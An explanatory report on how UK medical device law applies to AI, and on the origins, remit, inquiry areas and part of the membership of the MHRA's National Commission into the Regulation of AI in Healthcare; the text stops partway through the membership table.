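# The UK National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare: origins, membership, remit and evidence

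## How was medical AI regulated in the UK when the Commission began?

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare was a UK advisory body with no power to make law. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, set it up in September 2025 to advise on new rules for artificial intelligence in medicine. The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, and the government accepted all 44 in October, according to a government release, *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026).

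When the Commission began, much medical AI already fell under the general rules for medical devices, which also cover bandages and X-ray machines. Readers need to know how these rules work to understand much of what people later told the Commission.

### From a company's claims to the hospital

The MHRA is the "competent authority" for devices. It oversees and enforces compliance with the law on behalf of the Secretary of State for Health and Social Care, according to its 2026 questionnaire on planned reforms. It does not examine every product before sale. Manufacturers do much of that work, and independent organisations check the riskier products.

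The main law is *The Medical Devices Regulations 2002* (2002). It defines a medical device as any instrument, appliance, software or other article that its manufacturer intends for use on human beings for a purpose such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. The definition excludes products that work mainly as drugs. Because it includes software, AI did not need a separate category. Regulators call AI software that meets the definition "AI as a medical device", or AIaMD.

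A product's intended purpose is the use that the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions or in promotional material. The legal test therefore depends more on the company's claims than on the product's technology or where it is used. The MHRA's *Guidance on Ambient Voice Technology-Enabled Products* (2026) gives the example of software that reproduces a medical textbook on a screen. The software may help a doctor reach a diagnosis, but it is not a medical device, because reproducing a text is not a medical purpose. If a company's website implies that its product diagnoses disease, the rules apply even if the company adds the disclaimer "this product is not for diagnosis".

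A company with an AI tool that reads chest X-rays and marks the ones likely to show lung cancer, for example, starts by writing down that purpose. Detecting cancer is diagnosis, so the tool is a medical device. The wording matters because the company has to gather clinical evidence for the use it has claimed and later monitor that same use. The MHRA's *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023) treats a badly defined purpose as a potentially serious breach in its own right.

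The next step is to assign the product to one of four risk classes: class I is low risk, IIa and IIb are medium and III is high. The criteria come from an annex to a 1993 European directive, which British law preserves as it stood at the end of 2020, when the UK's transition out of the EU finished. The EU has since replaced that directive with a regulation. Two of the annex's rules matter most for software of this kind. Rule 10 puts a diagnostic product in class IIa if it "allows direct diagnosis", and in IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. Rule 12 puts anything the other rules don't cover in class I.

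The MHRA interprets "direct diagnosis" broadly. A product qualifies if it gives the diagnosis by itself, if it provides decisive information for making one, or if the company claims it can perform or support a clinician's diagnostic work. The X-ray tool would very probably meet the second or third test, which would make it class IIa. If the company and its assessor disagreed about the class, the Secretary of State would decide under regulation 7 of *The Medical Devices Regulations 2002*.

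A class I manufacturer declares for itself that its product meets the requirements. From class IIa upwards, the manufacturer needs a certificate from an approved body, an organisation designated to check devices before sale in Great Britain. According to the MHRA's *Call for Evidence* (2025), the body's assessors review the clinical evidence, risk management, manufacturing and quality systems, labelling and instructions. The company needs this certificate before it can register the X-ray tool with the MHRA and sell it.

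Under transitional arrangements dating from 2023, Great Britain also accepted many devices with a CE mark, the mark of conformity with EU rules. A hospital in Leeds could therefore buy the X-ray tool on the basis of a European certificate, with no further British check before sale. These arrangements had time limits. On 21 October 2026 the MHRA announced a plan to remove the limits for devices that comply with current EU rules, though the change still needs legislation, according to EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026).

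Once the tool is on sale, the manufacturer must carry out post-market surveillance, collecting and reviewing evidence about the tool in use to find and correct problems. New regulations tightened this duty in June 2025, three months before the Commission began. The manufacturer must now follow a written surveillance plan, investigate serious incidents and report them to the MHRA, warn customers when it has to correct a product, and look for rising trends, including among incidents too minor to report individually. Serious incidents include near misses that might have led to death or a serious decline in someone's health.

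Hospitals and clinicians have a different channel, the Yellow Card scheme, through which anyone in the UK can report a suspected problem with a medicine or device. Manufacturers must by law report serious incidents, whereas NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* only encourages organisations that use a device to report their concerns. A manufacturer may know little about how well its product is working if its customers don't report problems.

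### Note-takers and chatbots

Ambient voice technology is a harder case than the X-ray tool. This software, also called an AI scribe, turns the speech in a consultation into text, usually a draft of the clinical notes. When the Commission began, official advice distinguished two kinds of scribe. In April 2025, NHS England, which leads the health service in England, advised that tools which only produce a transcript were "likely not medical devices", while those that use generative AI to summarise "likely would qualify", as HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025) reported. In June NHS England went further, saying that any scribe that summarised consultations needed at least class I status, according to SSLMCs, an organisation of local committees that represent family doctors.

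Few companies appear to have advertised that they met this standard. For the review *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, researchers searched registers, procurement portals and company websites in the first half of November 2025 and found 118 AI scribes on offer to UK clinicians. Nine explicitly claimed class I status. The count covers public claims, so some of the other companies may have registered a product without advertising it as registered. But doctors choosing a scribe that autumn would usually have struggled to tell from the marketing whether it was a regulated device.

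The answer changed on 29 July 2026, although the definition in the Regulations had not. That day the MHRA published its guidance on scribes, and the MHRA and NHS England told hospitals in a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (NHS England, 2026), that tools intended solely to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review are not devices under the 2002 Regulations. Tools that support diagnosis or treatment, or that take clinical actions automatically, are still devices.

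The guidance gives nine worked examples to show which products the MHRA counts as medical devices. A scribe that summarises a consultation for the doctor to check is not a device. It becomes one if the company adds a "generated insights" button that suggests diagnoses, or if it orders follow-up tests without asking the clinician. Marketing can also make a scribe a device. Two of the scribes have identical functions and only summarise, but the one advertised as a product that "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" is a device, while the one described as an administrative aid is not.

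The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for hospital doctors, objected to this result in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*. It argued that similar tools could face different rules because of how companies market them. It also disputed that a summary is mere paperwork, because the software has to judge what was important enough to include and the doctor may then rely on that judgement. The MHRA's reading of the 2002 Regulations is hard to fault, because the definition rests on the manufacturer's stated purpose, so the College's complaint is better understood as one about the definition itself. The practical loss is also narrower than it might sound, because Class I status never brought an independent inspection. A scribe that only summarises now avoids registration with the MHRA and the legal duties of surveillance and incident reporting.

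The MHRA advised in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) that a language model such as ChatGPT is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer intends it only for general purposes and makes no medical claim for it. Yet the agency cited a survey in which just under one person in ten named a chatbot as their most-used source of health and care information. The device rules did not protect these users, though data protection and consumer law might still apply.

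Under MHRA's *Appendix 1*, part of its guidance on medical software, a program offered as a symptom checker may be a medical device if it matches a person's symptoms to a short list of conditions. It is class I by default, but if members of the public use it, even an indicative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis. That would make it class IIa, and an approved body would have to assess it. A general chatbot can produce much the same list from the same symptoms without falling under the device rules.

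The uncertain cases fall in between, when a general product adds a health feature. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives advice based on a person's medical records, in the United States but delayed its release in the UK and the EU while it worked through further compliance measures. Pye (2026) reported the delay in January 2026 in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK*.

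### Northern Ireland and the other regulators

All of this applies to Great Britain (England, Scotland and Wales). The MHRA is also the regulator in Northern Ireland, but there it works with EU device law under the Windsor Framework, the UK-EU agreement on Northern Ireland's trade. A manufacturer needs a CE mark to sell there, and the rules for assigning risk classes differ from the British ones. The guidance of July 2026 does not extend to Northern Ireland. In *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology*, the law firm Bristows suggested that this may be because it is still unclear how the EU will interpret its law on scribes. A product that is clearly not a device in Great Britain could therefore be one in Northern Ireland.

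Device law also covers only the product. Several other bodies oversee the people and organisations that use it:

- The Care Quality Commission inspects health and social care providers in England, and its inspectors may look at whether a provider has introduced a technology safely and trained its staff; Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own inspectorates.
- Professional regulators, such as the General Medical Council for doctors, hold individual clinicians to account for their practice, including their use of software.
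- The Information Commissioner's Office oversees data protection law, which applies to patient data whether or not the software is a device.
- The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether new technologies are useful enough for the health service to fund.
- NHS England requires suppliers of digital health products to complete a clinical safety assessment, known as DCB0129, so a scribe outside the device rules still faces that check.

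Compensation for harm is a separate matter. The barrister Kellar explained in *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* that a manufacturer may be liable for a defective product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, and a hospital or doctor may be liable for negligent care.

### A check made once

An approved body bases its certificate on evidence about a product at a particular time. That is reasonable for a scalpel, because the one a surgeon picks up next year will be the same as the one assessed. Software can change after the assessment. The manufacturer of the X-ray tool might retrain it on new images, which could improve its detection of one kind of tumour and worsen its detection of another. A scribe built on another company's language model may change for reasons outside its manufacturer's control. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*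 found, from the agency's own product tests, that large shifts in a device's behaviour can come from the model alone.

An AI tool's performance can also vary with where it is used, so a single assessment before sale cannot cover every setting. An X-ray tool may perform well on the scanners that produced its training images but less well on another hospital's older machines. In its guidance on scribes, NHS England warns that accuracy may drop with some accents and regional dialects, and with people who speak English as a second language or have speech disorders. It therefore asks hospitals to collect their own monitoring data, independently of the manufacturer.

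In 2025, the law only partly addressed software updates. According to the NHS's *Writing the intended purpose statement for software medical devices*, the approved body had to review any update that changed a product's intended purpose. Updates that left the stated purpose alone but changed the pattern of errors were harder to regulate. An outside assessment of every such update would be slow for a product that might change monthly. Under post-market surveillance alone, the manufacturer would find a fault only after the software had made mistakes with real patients, and only if someone noticed and reported them.

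A manufacturer has to document how it developed and tested its software, but if it builds on a language model from elsewhere, the necessary records may not exist or may belong to another company. The MHRA acknowledged in 2023 that it might be hard for such products to comply, but said they were not exempt. The Commission later concluded that current approaches suited products that were "more static and easier to reliably assess at a single point in time", as quoted in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

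The MHRA was working on reform before the Commission existed, and published a programme of changes for software and AI in 2023. Its 2026 draft amendment to the Regulations addresses the problem of updates directly. A manufacturer could write a plan of the changes it expects to make and, once an approved body had approved the plan, make those changes. The government expected to adopt the amendment in December 2026 and bring it into force in June 2027, if Parliament agreed, according to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA publishes draft amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*. A larger change may follow, as the government proposed amendments to its Health Bill in September 2026 that would support the future development of a licensing regime for medical devices, according to Healthcare Today's *MHRA regulatory reform amendments tabled* (2026).

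## Who set up the Commission, and why?

The MHRA set up the Commission, but ministers led the announcement. The UK government's press release of 26 September 2025, *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*, opened with statements from Liz Kendall, the science and technology secretary, and Zubir Ahmed, the health innovation minister, followed by one from Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive.

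Accounts differ slightly on whether the MHRA or the government created the Commission. The Health Research Authority (2025), which oversees health research, reported that the government had launched it. The Commission's chair, the eye doctor Alastair Denniston, said the same in *The future regulation of AI in healthcare* in November 2025. The difference matters little in practice, because the MHRA is an executive agency of the Department of Health and Social Care, which means it has its own management but is part of the department.

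The Commission was to advise on new rules that the government said would be published in 2026. Kendall wanted experts to come together so that patients could benefit "quickly and safely". Ahmed said AI could transform healthcare, "but only if we get the regulation right". Tallon wanted regulation to keep up with innovation while maintaining safety and public confidence. He promised that the MHRA "will act on the recommendations of the Commission".

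AI scribes were the only specific example the government gave of a technology that regulatory uncertainty was holding back. It cited early tests in which scribes had cut paperwork enough for emergency departments to see more patients. The Commission would also provide "regulatory clarity" on AI for radiology and pathology, and on systems that monitor patients at home and alert staff when a patient gets worse.

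Uncertainty about the rules may not have been keeping these tools out of hospitals. According to UK government figures, AI already helped doctors interpret brain scans in every stroke unit in England, and half of hospital trusts were deploying it to help diagnose conditions such as lung cancer. UK clinicians could also choose from 118 AI scribes that November. Tallon called the rules on scribes "slightly ambiguous" at a conference on 1 October, according to Digital Health's *'We can't afford to wait years for AI regulation' says Tallon*. The problem was probably that suppliers and hospitals could not tell which duties applied to them. This matters because a hospital that guesses wrong may end up using an unregistered device, but it is less serious than a product being blocked. The government also cited a 42% fall in diagnostic errors at hospitals using AI, but it did not name the research,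 so the figure is hard to assess.

### Two plans and an unfinished reform

The Commission grew out of two plans that the UK government published in July 2025. The first, *Fit for the future*, is a ten-year plan for the NHS in England. In it, ministers promised to make the NHS "the most AI-enabled care system in the world". The plan's executive summary gives no measure for this, so it is hard to know what would count as success. Some of the supporting commitments are more concrete. From 2027 the NHS would start rolling out validated AI diagnostic tools and deploy AI scribes and other administrative AI across the service. By 2035, AI would be part of most clinical pathways, the standard sequences of care for particular conditions.

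The government promised to review the existing regulations in 2025 and publish a new framework for medical devices, including AI, in 2026. The framework would create "faster, risk proportionate and more predictable routes to market". The MHRA would take a more "pro-innovation" approach while maintaining safety, and would make the country the "fastest and safest place" in the world to regulate AI and software. The dates probably explain some of the hurry that followed, because the new rules had to come first if the NHS was to deploy AI everywhere from 2027.

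The government, however, saw regulation as only one of the obstacles. The plan criticises a system that often demands "perfection from new products, even when the status quo is poor". It also describes problems that new device rules could do little to fix: the NHS treats companies as sellers when it could work with them, gives its managers little reason to try anything new, and makes it hard for a product proven in one hospital to spread to others.

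The second plan, the government's *Life Sciences Sector Plan*, is part of the UK's industrial strategy and treats regulation largely as a matter of economic competition. In the foreword, three cabinet ministers described the government as "a builder, not a blocker" and promised to remove regulatory hurdles. They wanted the MHRA to become "a faster, more agile regulator". They also set targets for the UK to have the leading life sciences economy in Europe by 2030 and the third most important in the world by 2035, behind the United States and China. Another target was for the UK to be among the three fastest countries in Europe at getting medicines and medical technology to patients by 2030, which the government would judge partly by how quickly the MHRA licensed or registered products.

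The second plan was less definite about AI. *UK sets plan to be Euro life sciences leader*, from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the government wanted to invest in the MHRA and expand the AI Airlock, the agency's supervised programme for testing AI products. But that August, the law firm RWK Goodman (2025) wrote that many of the plan's statements about reviewing AI rules still looked like declarations of intent.

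The MHRA's own reform programme, the Software and AI as a Medical Device Change Programme, dates from 2023 and predates both plans. According to the MHRA's Call for Evidence, the programme aimed to give patients a high degree of protection while making the UK known for responsible innovation in medical software.

By the summer of 2025 the MHRA had changed the law on what happens after a device goes on sale, through surveillance duties that took effect in June. The law on what happens before sale still rested on the Regulations of 2002. In its July newsletter, the MHRA (2025) said that a "Pre-market Statutory Instrument", a piece of secondary legislation which ministers make under powers in an existing Act, would come later that year. It would let in certain devices that regulators in the United States, Canada or Australia had already cleared, so that the UK's own approval route could concentrate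 on technologies new to the market, including AI. In August the agency was still finalising the draft, according to a blog post by the MHRA (2025).

A new law on devices would also not have covered some AI. The Change Programme concerned software that counts as a medical device, and much of the AI in healthcare does not. The MHRA accepted in December 2025 that a future framework should consider these other tools. Digital Health reported that Denniston had made a broader point at the October conference, saying that developers had made great progress in getting the technology ready and that the health system now had to get ready too. He wanted the Commission to look beyond the product because an AI tool can disrupt a patient's whole route through care.

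### Advice without powers

The MHRA's official web page, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, describes the Commission as an "expert, non-statutory advisory body". Non-statutory means that no Act of Parliament created it. The Commission could not make or change rules, approve or ban products, or force companies to hand over their test data. The MHRA and ministers had no legal duty to accept its advice or reply to it.

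The launch announcement did not call the Commission independent, and Cathie Sudlow, a commissioner from the University of Edinburgh, called it an "MHRA-led Commission" in her statement at the launch. The MHRA's *Summary minutes* of the first meeting, on 15 October 2025, later described it as an "independent, non-statutory advisory group hosted by" the agency. The commissioners could reach their own conclusions, but no statute protected that freedom, and the MHRA provided their secretariat and received their advice.

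The Commission's advice could take effect through changes to the MHRA's guidance or to the 2002 Regulations. The MHRA can rewrite its guidance without Parliament, and it planned from the start to use the Commission's early advice for this, particularly on scribes. The scribe guidance of July 2026 shows how much an agency can do this way. Changing the 2002 Regulations is slower because it needs ministers and Parliament. Poddar (2025), in *UK sets up AI health commission to shape medical regulations by 2026*, reported on the day of the launch that parts of the new framework would probably need legislation.

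Tallon's promise to act on the recommendations therefore went well beyond what the Commission's status required. The official wording was more cautious a year later. The MHRA's press release for the final report, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), said that the government and the agency would "carefully consider" the recommendations and respond in due course. The government made a political choice when it accepted all 44 the following month. Acceptance did not itself change any rule, because officials still had to write the guidance and ministers had to put legislation to Parliament.

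The arrangement did save time. The commissioners first met 19 days after the announcement, which would have been impossible if Parliament had needed to pass an Act first. Tallon told the October conference that "we cannot afford to wait years" and that he did not want a commission that took three years to report. Denniston expected the work to last up to a year.

The promised result had also become more modest by the end of 2025. At the launch, the government said a new rulebook would be published in 2026. In December, the MHRA told people answering the Call for Evidence that it would publish the Commission's recommendations in 2026.

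### Speed, growth and safety

Everyone involved gave roughly the same reasons for having a Commission. They wanted patients to get useful AI sooner, companies to invest in Britain, and the technology to be safe. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the page on which the agency published the final report, gives all three in one sentence about the Commission's mission. People differed in which reason they gave first and how they connected it to the others.

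The government put speed first. Its announcement has "Accelerate" in the title and begins with the NHS getting quicker access to the latest tools. The government said that British patients would benefit before anyone else, and that clear rules would attract technology companies to develop and use their products in the UK. It treated safety mostly as a condition on how this should happen. Kendall, for example, wanted the UK to lead in making the technology available "in the safest possible way".

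Tallon talked more about clarity. He told Bloomberg that no country had yet worked out how to update its device rules for AI, and that companies and health services found it hard to know what to expect, according to a summary of the interview in PYMNTS's *UK Forms National Commission to Regulate AI in Health Care* (2025). The UK would not simply copy the EU's AI Act, which technology companies had criticised as too restrictive. But he also said "less regulation isn't always the right answer", because doctors and patients had to be able to trust the AI they used. On this view, making AI safe mostly helps it spread quickly, because few people will use a tool they distrust.

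Tallon also had a fairly definite idea of what the new rules should look like. Al-Faruque (2025), in *MHRA's Tallon says agency wants risk-proportionate device, AI regulation*, reported his remarks at a conference in San Diego. Tallon said the EU's newer device laws had stretched the organisations that check products, so devices took much longer to reach patients. He concluded that regulators should match their scrutiny to the risk. For AI, he expected a lower barrier before sale, a "series of hurdles" in place of a single high one, and much closer monitoring afterwards. He added that he did not want to prejudge the Commission's work, but the report appeared on 15 October, the day the commissioners first met and two months before they opened their Call for Evidence.

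Denniston argued that holding back new technology can endanger patients as much as regulating it too loosely. Patients lose the benefit of a good tool while they wait for it, and the small companies that build many of these tools may not survive the wait. In his November article, he set out three principles, that regulation should be safe, fast and trusted, and compared AI to the discovery of X-rays, which doctors also had to learn to use without harming people.

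He is right that waiting can harm patients, for example by delaying a tool that finds cancers earlier. But if the tool misses cancers, the delay protects patients, and the regulator does not know which kind of tool it has until the evidence is in. His argument is therefore a better case for testing products faster than for testing them less.

Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair, a family doctor and the Patient Safety Commissioner for England, gave the bluntest warnings. In *We need to ensure that AI in healthcare is safe*, Hughes (2025) cautioned against treating AI as a panacea. She listed opaque algorithms, performance that drifts over time, invented output and bias, and she feared that AI could widen health inequalities, erode clinicians' skills and reduce human contact in care. Even so, she favoured much the same design as Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, in nearly the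 same words: "a series of hurdles rather than the high jump". Before the public had sent in any evidence, she and Tallon had both settled on easier entry with more checks later, though their worries differed.

Some of the published doubts were about whether the Commission would speed anything up. *New UK Commission to set regulatory rulebook for AI in healthcare*, an article by Trust and Ryan Millett for the law firm Burges Salmon, noted that the MHRA already had device reforms due in 2026. It was unclear, the article said, whether the Commission would further delay the new legislation or how the MHRA would put its advice into practice. The worry about delay was reasonable, because the pre-market legislation that the MHRA had promised for 2025 slipped, and the government then expected to adopt it in December 2026. Nothing published shows that the Commission caused this, and the timetable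 was already under strain before the Commission existed.

Others worried that new rules would drive companies away. When someone raised this at the October conference, Tallon answered that the UK needed neither overregulation nor "deregulation that puts patients at risk", and that only losing the public's trust was guaranteed to slow innovation. ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the University of Cambridge, where the commissioner Neil Lawrence is a professor, makes a similar case. It calls the choice between regulating AI and innovating with it a "false dichotomy", because much of the innovation people hope for cannot happen without trustworthy institutions. That is plausible for the technology as a whole, but it doesn't help much with a single product, because patients still go without the product for six months if testing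 takes six months longer.

Jennifer Dixon, a commissioner and chief executive of the charity the Health Foundation, raised a more practical difficulty in the MHRA's press release when the final report came out. She said the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to introduce AI safely and monitor it on the scale now needed. This matters for the plan to ask for less proof before a product goes on sale, because hospitals would have to do more of the checking and their staff would have to find the time for it.

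## What was the Commission asked to answer?

The MHRA gave the Commission two tasks. The larger task was to recommend a new regulatory framework for AI in healthcare. The more urgent one was to advise on guidance the MHRA could issue in the meantime, since companies and hospitals needed some answers before any new law was in place.

Public inquiries usually have terms of reference, a document that sets their questions and limits. The MHRA does not appear to have published any for the Commission. The remit is instead spread across the Commission's official web page, the background note at the top of its minutes and the Call for Evidence. On the web page, the MHRA asked the commissioners to "review current regulations" and recommend a framework, but did not define the scope of "AI in healthcare". This left the MHRA free to describe the remit differently as the year went on.

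### The framework and the report

The Commission only had to make recommendations to ministers and the MHRA, who have to make the rules that would form the framework. The framework and the Commission's report are easy to confuse because the government announced the Commission and a "regulatory rulebook" for 2026 together. The MHRA made the distinction clear in the minutes of the first meeting, where it set out a plan for monthly meetings until May 2026 and recommendations by that summer.

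The publication date then slipped a little. In March 2026 the commissioners still expected to publish in early summer. By 18 May, when Denniston briefed a board at NHS England, the report was due in September, according to *Board Committee updates* by the board's chair, Dash (2026). It came out on 10 September, which met the Commission's deadline only if summer includes early September.

The promise of a framework in 2026 was much harder to keep. In its June report on the responses to the Call for Evidence, the MHRA (2026) wrote that it would start to "consider implementation" with the health system and government after the recommendations were published. That left less than four months of the year to draft the new rules, consult on them and take any legislation through Parliament. The commissioners are hardly to blame, because the government had promised the framework on a timetable that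 gave them most of the available time.

### The urgent question of AI scribes

For the interim guidance, the MHRA asked for advice on "urgent areas of uncertainty" and named AI scribes as an example. The government was more emphatic in its launch announcement, promising that the Commission would "immediately review" such technology.

Much of the uncertainty came from official advice, including the MHRA's own. The law firm Bristows traced it to the MHRA's February 2025 guidance on digital mental health products, which the firm called ambiguously written. NHS England's advice on scribes then added to the confusion. Bristows read it as treating all scribes as medical devices, although NHS England had made an exception for tools that only transcribe. The Commission's most urgent job was therefore partly to help the MHRA clear up this confusion.

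The MHRA published the interim guidance, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), on 29 July, ten months after the launch and only six weeks before the Commission's final report. Under it, scribes that only summarise no longer counted as medical devices. The MHRA corrected its mental health guidance on the same day, and NHS England removed its own explanation of the device rules.

The extent of the Commission's contribution to the guidance is unclear. In their joint letter to hospitals, NHS England and the MHRA wrote that the guidance reflected the Commission's recommendation for "a clear, risk-proportionate approach". But the MHRA did not mention the Commission when it explained the guidance's purpose, and its summaries of the Commission's first six meetings, from October 2025 to March 2026, do not mention scribes. Dash noted that scribes came up at the May briefing, when the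 Department of Health and Social Care and NHS England were still discussing joint guidance on using scribes and whether scribes needed regulation. The MHRA published its answer on regulation ten weeks later.

The commissioners may well have given advice in papers or conversations that the short public minutes leave out. Even so, a call for a risk-proportionate approach does not settle whether a summarising scribe is a device. Someone could accept the principle and still think a summary that might omit a drug allergy is risky enough to regulate. The letter is good evidence that the Commission advised the MHRA, but it only weakly supports the claim that this advice decided the outcome.

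Tallon said that the NHS, suppliers and clinicians had been asking "where the regulatory line sits", as quoted in HTN's *MHRA clarifies regulatory medical devices status of ambient voice technologies* (2026), and the guidance gave them an answer. A rule that every summarising scribe was a device would have been just as clear, though harder to reconcile with the legal definition. In *Ambient voice technology regulation*, the trade association techUK welcomed the MHRA's choice and called the earlier treatment of scribes as devices "a cautionary, interim position". BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reported the dismay of doctors and patient advocates, who argued that the MHRA was relying on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they had not been trained to assess. The direction of the decision was not very surprising, because the government had described the task from the start as "accelerating access"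 to scribes.

### Five areas of inquiry

The MHRA asked for information and opinions on five areas relating to the framework in the Call for Evidence. The accompanying web page, MHRA's *Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, listed four topics. It left out the overlap between different kinds of regulation and whether people use products as intended. It also referred to "AI medical devices" instead of the full document's broader "AI health technologies". These differences made the inquiry appear narrower on the web page than it was.

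**What the rules need to be safe, fast and trusted.** Safety, speed and trust, the aims Denniston had set out in November, can conflict. Suppose a company has tested a tool for spotting skin cancer at two hospitals with good results, but few of the patients had dark skin. Selling it now would help many people sooner, but a larger study would show whether it works for everyone. The MHRA asked how to keep patients safe while limiting the time and money companies spend on compliance, and what should count as a "medical device".

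According to the MHRA's minutes, the commissioners had agreed by January 2026 that moving some of the burden of proof to after a product goes on sale, with stronger oversight at that stage, could strike a better balance. The skin cancer tool would then reach patients earlier. But this would be safe only if someone then checked its results for patients with dark skin and could withdraw it quickly if those results were poor.

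**Do people use products for their intended purpose?** A manufacturer's stated purpose does not bind the people who use the product. A doctor might ask a scribe built on a language model what a patient's symptoms suggest, and get an answer. In its guidance on scribes, the MHRA accepted that generative AI sometimes works outside its stated purpose, even when the user has not asked it to, but said that misuse does not by itself give a product a new intended purpose. A scribe that regularly offers diagnoses could therefore still count in law as an administrative tool.

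The MHRA expects manufacturers to design their products to prevent this, but Bristows pointed out that it has no jurisdiction over software that is not a device. The firm suggested that the MHRA could treat a manufacturer's failure to limit its scribe as an implied medical claim, which would make the scribe a device. Someone would still have to notice what doctors were using the scribe for, which was the problem the Commission had asked about.

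**Checks before and after sale.** An assessment before sale cannot cover later changes to the software, and checking a product after sale is hard because the necessary information is in different places. Suppose the X-ray tool finds nothing on a patient's scan and the hospital diagnoses lung cancer eight months later. The hospital knows about the cancer and the manufacturer knows how the tool works, but unless one of them connects the diagnosis to the earlier scan, neither learns that the tool may have missed a tumour.

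The MHRA asked how hospitals and manufacturers should share information of this kind. It also asked about tools that an institution builds for its own use. A hospital that does this is both the maker and the user, so it might be the only organisation looking for faults.

**Overlap between different kinds of regulation.** At their second meeting, in November 2025, the commissioners discussed the existing sources of assurance, including device regulation, clinical safety standards, NICE's evaluations and the regulation of professionals, according to the MHRA's minutes. Having many checks does not guarantee that one of them will catch a problem. Suppose an AI scribe omits a patient's penicillin allergy from the notes, the doctor approves them without noticing, and a colleague later prescribes penicillin, which harms the patient. The MHRA does not regulate scribes that only summarise. The supplier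 may have completed NHS England's safety assessment, the General Medical Council may decide that the doctor made an understandable mistake, and the Care Quality Commission may find that the hospital trained its staff properly. Each body could reasonably be satisfied with its own part despite the harm to the patient.

Overlap can also mean a company has to prove the same thing several times, so the commissioners had to look for duplication as well as gaps. The Call for Evidence had no question specifically about duplication, although one on how to share responsibility for safe use was closely related.

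**Liability across the supply chain.** Liability is legal responsibility for harm, while accountability is the wider duty to answer for a decision or a product. The MHRA asked people to consider a clinician who wrongly overrules a correct AI tool, and one who follows a tool that is wrong. Making clinicians liable only in the first case would give them a reason to defer to the tool, and making them liable only in the second would give them a reason to ignore it.

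These cases are also simpler than many real ones would be, because they involve only a clinician and a tool. A scribe company may build its product on another company's language model. If an update to that model makes the scribe leave out allergies, an injured patient might blame the model's developer, the scribe company, the hospital or the doctor. The commissioners agreed in November that unclear liability was "a significant blocker" to the use of AI in healthcare. This was a month before the Call for Evidence opened, so their view rested on their own experience.

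### From AI products to the whole health service

The official description of the Commission became broader over the year. At the launch, the HRA wrote that the Commission would advise the MHRA on regulating "AI products", and the MHRA used the same phrase in the minutes until March 2026. In June, the MHRA still said the Commission's purpose was to advise the agency, but added that the final recommendations would go to "the MHRA, health system and wider government". By September, the MHRA wrote that the Commission "was established to advise government". Its work now extended beyond devices to "accountability, transparency, clinical practice, organisational governance and system-wide level assurance". The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety in England, also described the Commission as an adviser to the government in *Our response to the National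 Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026).

The September wording does not quite match the Commission's origins, because the government had originally announced a body to advise the MHRA. But by September the MHRA was mostly describing work the commissioners had been doing for months. The five areas of December 2025 already included health professionals, health services and liability. According to the MHRA's minutes, in March 2026 the commissioners discussed whether to accredit hospitals for "AI readiness" (having the systems, governance and skills to use AI safely) and planned to take up professional practice in April.

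There was good reason to look beyond device law, because changing it could not answer all of the MHRA's questions. The Regulatory Horizons Council, an expert group that advised the government on rules for new technology, had earlier recommended that a hospital and a manufacturer agree before using an AI tool how they would monitor it and what they would do if they had to withdraw it. The MHRA supported the idea but thought it belonged in procurement rules rather than device law, according to a summary of the government's response in *Reference Materials and NICE*, a British Orthopaedic Association page. A commission confined to device law could not have taken the matter further, but this one recommended that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers set out each side's responsibilities, as HTN reported.

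Denniston and Hughes similarly wrote in their foreword to the MHRA's June report that some of the problems people had raised "might be better mitigated through governance, oversight or training" than through national regulation.

But the wider the Commission's advice became, the less of it the MHRA could carry out. The agency cannot tell the General Medical Council how to judge a doctor, or give a hospital money to monitor its software. Advice on those matters will take effect only if other organisations choose to act on it.

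Liability was even further out of reach, because courts and Parliament decide who must pay when a patient is harmed. According to Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal group chaired by one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, was already preparing a statement on liability for harm caused by AI. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, published its own guidance on the subject on the day the Commission reported.

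The Commission also had no authority over the devolved governments, which run their own health services, or over the EU device law that applies in Northern Ireland.

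## Who sat on the Commission, and how independent was it?

The government named 12 commissioners when it launched the Commission in September 2025. Most ran health organisations or held senior university posts, and several were practising doctors. The table gives their posts and expertise as the MHRA listed them on the Commission's web page, with a few details from the launch announcement.

| Commissioner | Post | Expertise |
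|---|---|---|
| Alastair Denniston (chair) | Professor at the University of Birmingham; honorary consultant at University Hospitals Birmingham; head of CERSI-AI, a research centre on the regulation of medical AI | Regulatory science (how to test and regulate new products); eye medicine |
| Henrietta Hughes (deputy chair) | Patient Safety Commissioner for England | Patient safety; general practice |
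| Jennifer Dixon | Chief executive, the Health Foundation | Health policy and quality of care |
| Ricardo Baptista Leite | Chief executive, HealthAI, an international agency for responsible AI in health | Medicine; ethical use of AI in health systems |
| Brian Anderson | Chief executive, Coalition for Health AI, United States | Digital health |
| Richard Stubbs | Chief executive, Health Innovation Yorkshire & Humber | Partnerships between the NHS, universities and industry |
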